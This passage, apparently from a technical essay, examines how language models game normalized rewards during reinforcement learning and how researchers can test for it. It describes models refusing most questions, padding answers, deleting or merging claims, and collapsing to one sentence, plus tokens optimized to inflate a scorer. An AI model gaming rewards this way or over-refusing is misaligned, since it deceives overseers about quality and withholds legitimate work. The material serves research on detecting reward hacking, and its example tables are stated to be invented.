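(ΔN − R × ΔD) ÷ (D + ΔD)

As long as the new denominator is positive, the change in reward has the same sign as ΔN − R × ΔD. The researcher should work out this sign from the intended changes and write it down before running the scorer. The formula is an identity, so if the prediction is wrong, the scorer must have counted something differently from what the researcher intended.

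Scoring the unedited responses twice shows how much the reward varies by chance. This matters when the reward depends on counting claims, because an automatic extractor often lists different claims for the same answer.

Deletion needs more care than the other edits, because removing a false claim improves the answer and should raise the reward. The warning sign is a reward that rises while the answer becomes less useful. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied filters that delete every claim below a confidence threshold. Strict filters often left little or nothing of the answer, and an empty answer still counted as factual. A suitable check is their *conditional sufficient correctness*, which tests whether answers that originally held enough correct information to answer the question still do after the deletion. It excludes answers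 that were useless from the start, so they can't make the deletion look harmful.

Appending predictable text to a response tests whether any reward based on average confidence can be gamed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) shows that four such rewards all take an average over tokens and then transform it. If the transformation preserves order, appending text with above-average confidence raises all four. The appended text should include a problem the model has already solved, because Zhao and colleagues saw a model learn to append one.

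If the division is in the training loss, as in GRPO, these edits may leave the reward unchanged. The researcher should then record the weight on each token, which is the advantage divided by the response's length.

### An invented batch

The figures in this table are invented. The biographies are scored by factual precision, solution C by its share of correct steps, and answer D by log-probability per token.

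| Response and edit | Numerator | Denominator | Reward | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography A: add 5 true, irrelevant claims | 8 → 13 | 10 → 15 | 0.80 → 0.87 | Up |
| Biography B: the same edit | 18 → 21 | 20 → 25 | 0.90 → 0.84 | Up |
| Biography A: delete the 2 riskiest claims | 8 → 7 | 10 → 8 | 0.80 → 0.88 | Up |
| Solution C: split each correct step in two | 4 → 8 | 5 → 9 | 0.80 → 0.89 | Up |
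| Solution C: merge everything into one step | 4 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 0.80 → 1.00 | Down |
| Answer D: append 50 predictable tokens | −80 → −85 | 100 → 150 | −0.80 → −0.57 | Up |

Two predictions fail, and the separate counts show why. Biography B gained five true claims, but its numerator rose by only three because the verifier wrongly rejected two of them. Such mistakes are common: when two people checked the claim verifier that Amatya and colleagues used, they upheld 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, counting only claims on which the two people agreed. The fall in biography B's reward is therefore not evidence that the reward resists filler.

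The merged step in solution C contains an error, so it should have scored zero. The scorer accepted it, which means a model could raise its reward by merging steps.

The deletion removed one true claim and one false one from biography A. The higher reward is harmless if the true claim was a minor detail, but not if it was the main reason the person is famous.

### Scoring with and without exclusions

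Health officials already use a version of the deletion test. Under CMS guidance, designers of a quality measure with exceptions based on a patient's preference or a clinician's judgement should always score it both with and without the exception, and show the proportion of excepted cases for each group they compare. They must also consider whether the provider can influence the patient's preference, which would make the denominator controllable. In its *Measure Testing Summary Template*, CMS asks for the rationale behind each exclusion and for sensitivity analyses.

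These rules apply to the designers of a measure. The rule for clinics is weaker, because the eCQI Resource Center's definition allows them to report how many valid exceptions they made but does not require it.

For a language model, the equivalent is to compute accuracy with and without refusals in the denominator and to publish the refusal rate. KnowRL, the method whose released model learned to refuse most questions, would fail this test. When Amatya and colleagues checked it, accuracy rose if refusals were excluded from the denominator but fell from 1.8% to 0.4% if they were included.

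Amatya and colleagues plotted FactGRPO's reward against filler claims and found that it rises. Their plot comes close to the filler test, but it compares different answers, and those with more filler may differ in other ways, such as length or how well known the person is. Adding filler to the same answer removes these differences.

### What fixed edits can miss

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used both edits and training to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. GPT-4o made eight types of edit to mathematics solutions or their questions. It also checked that the harmless edits preserved the reasoning, and the researchers inspected the pairs of original and edited text whose rewards differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in reward for two reward models with 7 billion parameters each.

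| Edit | Desired change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make more concise | None | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | None | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair with another question | Large fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | Large fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Large fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
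| Remove the question | Large fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers ignored changes of style, as they should, but neither caught errors reliably. The paper is less clear about which errors each one misses. Its text describes Skywork as better at noticing a mismatched question, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

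Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork gain was style by rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had lowered the reward by only 0.02. Part of this contrast may come from the scorers, since the fixed edits used the larger Skywork scorer and the training used the smaller one. Training would plausibly also find wordings that the original solutions did not contain.

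Passing a test on fixed responses therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe to use in training. The flaws a test can find also depend on the edits it uses. None of the eight types cut a solution short, so the test could not have revealed that the Qwen scorer would accept an opening sentence alone. Extending the deletion edit until only that sentence remained might have revealed it.

A stronger test searches for text that raises the reward. Tiwari and colleagues optimized 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions and appended them to eight solutions to unseen problems. This raised the small Skywork scorer's average reward from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same search did not work against the Qwen scorer, which takes the minimum over steps, but that scorer still failed completely in training.

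### Comparing denominators during training

The organ procurement reform left no region on the old measure for comparison, but a developer can train the same model twice, once with the normalized reward N/D and once with N/c. The constant c is the average denominator of the starting model's responses, so both rewards begin at about the same size. If the division is in the loss, the comparison run divides the loss by a constant instead.

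Dividing a reward by a constant also creates incentives. If the reward is the number of supported claims divided by 20, every extra supported claim raises it, so the model in the comparison run may learn to write more while the model in the normalized run learns to write less. Comparing both with the starting model's answers to the same prompts shows which one changed. Dividing the loss by a constant has a milder effect. *ARLArena* (2026) points out that without division by each response's own length, longer responses get proportionally more weight.

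The definition of a response also matters when agents work over many turns. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) warns that one attempt at a task may be split into several training samples for incidental reasons, such as retokenizing the text. Averaging over samples then gives some attempts extra weight. The system instead averages over all tokens in each attempt. It does not average over all tokens in a batch because that became unstable when many long, bad samples appeared together.

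The two runs should differ in only one division. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) treats how to average the loss and how to divide by spread as separate choices, and compares several versions of each. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation was only marginally better than the alternatives for spread.

The researcher should also compare the runs both at equal numbers of updates and at equal numbers of generated tokens, because if one run's answers become twice as long, the same number of updates takes far more computing time.

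### How many runs?

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different accuracies. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this kind of training, gives the number of runs needed for each version as

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference in accuracy the researcher wants to detect. The formula gives the number of runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ at the 5% significance level. With a σ of 5 percentage points, each version needs about 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

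Few researchers can do 99 runs, but many will need fewer. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same formula gives about four runs for a 2-point difference. A short pilot with the researcher's own model is therefore a better guide to the number of runs than a general rule.

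Detecting a change in the denominator may take fewer runs than detecting a change in accuracy. For example, if training halves the number of claims in an answer, that drop can be clear after a few seeds even if the change in accuracy isn't.

The researcher should choose the seeds in advance and report every run, as *DISCOVER* (2026) did for a method of choosing training data. With 5% of the data, the method lost to random selection in a single run but was ahead on average after three. With 10%, it won all three runs by an average of 3.25 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that seeds, prompt format and hardware can shift scores, and that reinforcement learning on models like DeepSeek-R1's smaller versions brought little or no statistically significant gain.

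### What to log, and what would count against the prediction

The researcher should regularly log the numerator, the denominator, their ratio and a judgement of quality that uses none of them. The ratio alone can hide a fall in quality. One of Verma's search agents kept a reward of about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The quality check also needs enough questions. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

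The run also has to last long enough. In one of the KnowRL runs by Amatya and colleagues, the refusal rates in successive fifths of training were 7%, 14%, 34%, 93% and 97%. A researcher who stopped after two fifths would have seen the rate rise only from 7% to 14%.

Suppose the prediction is that the division causes gaming. The researcher should decide before training how to read each result:

| Result, averaged over seeds | Reading |
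|---|---|
| The denominator moves as predicted only in the normalized run; the reward rises but quality doesn't | Supports the prediction |
| The denominator moves equally in both runs | Against it: something else caused the move |
| The denominator moves only in the normalized run, and quality rises | Against it: the division caused a useful change |
| The denominator stays put and the reward rises | Against it: look for better work or a fault in the numerator |
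| The denominator stays put in a long run whose starting responses already varied | Against it, for this model and length of training |

A result with wide error bars doesn't belong in any of these rows. The quality judgement can also be wrong. When Amatya and colleagues changed the judge for one set of short questions, up to a third of the grades changed, so it is worth having people check a sample.

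### Four alternatives

If a reward fails, the designer can replace the denominator with a constant or an outside measurement, pair the ratio with another measure, or set an explicit penalty per unit. The next table shows how the edits affect each of these alternatives, again with invented figures. Biography A has 8 supported claims out of 10 and covers 6 of the 10 facts in a reference article. The deletion removes one false claim and one covered fact.

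| Reward | Original | Add 5 true, irrelevant claims | Delete 2 claims | Split each true claim in two | Add 5 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Constant: supported claims ÷ 20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Outside: reference facts covered ÷ 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Paired: harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
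| Price: supported claims − 0.5 × all claims | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

Dividing by a constant removes the gain from deletion. However, filler and splitting then raise the reward far more than they do under precision, and false claims carry no penalty.

The outside measurement is the only one that resists filler, deletion and splitting, because it counts each reference fact once. But the reference may be incomplete. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. A model rewarded for covering the article would get no reward for the other claims, however useful, and it could still add false claims without losing any reward.

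Pairing the ratio with coverage makes deletion lower the reward and keeps the penalty for false claims. Filler and splitting still raise the reward slightly through the precision term. The weights matter too. FactGRPO paired precision with a relevance bonus, but the bonus added only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. Amatya and colleagues trained the model with and without the bonus and found no measurable benefit, though both runs were short.

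With an explicit penalty per claim, the designer can calculate exactly what the model gains from each choice. If a supported claim earns 1 and every claim incurs a penalty of 0.5, adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever it is more than 50% likely to be supported, even if nobody wanted it. Raising the penalty discourages guesses but can't stop filler that is certain to be true unless the penalty reaches 1, at which point no claim can increase the reward.

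For long answers, the paired design is probably the best starting point, provided the precision half counts only claims that help answer the question. For short questions, where the designer knows how many there are, a fixed number of questions with a penalty for wrong answers is simpler.

### How far the human record transfers

The arithmetic is the same for a doctor and a language model, so the ways people have gamed such rewards are a good guide to which changes will raise a model's reward, but a poor guide to how heavily the model will use them. British doctors could have excluded every patient who missed a target, but the typical practice excluded about 5% of patients, whereas KnowRL's released model refused 93% of questions.

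Professional norms explain part of the difference. A doctor who removes a patient from the count to earn a bonus knows that colleagues would disapprove. Instructions might give a model a similar norm, but in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models on puzzle games they could win by cheating, telling them to follow the rules had less effect than expected. Those experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show whether training could instil a stronger norm.

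People can also work out how to game a rule before anyone has tried to. A practice manager can read the payment formula and calculate how many exceptions would earn the payment. Training needs no such plan, but it can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the model's responses, however much reward other behaviour would get. If each update uses 2,048 responses, a trick that appears once in 10,000 responses will occur about 20 times in 100 updates, and each time it beats the group's average, training makes it more likely. The record of how people have gamed such rules may therefore include schemes that a model would not find, and miss odd ones, such as the single opening sentence, that no person would try.

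The threat of an audit can deter a doctor who has never faced one, but a check during training affects the model only if its result changes the reward. Suppose a trick adds 0.1 to the reward and the developer checks 5% of responses at random. The penalty for getting caught must exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 for the trick to lower the average reward.
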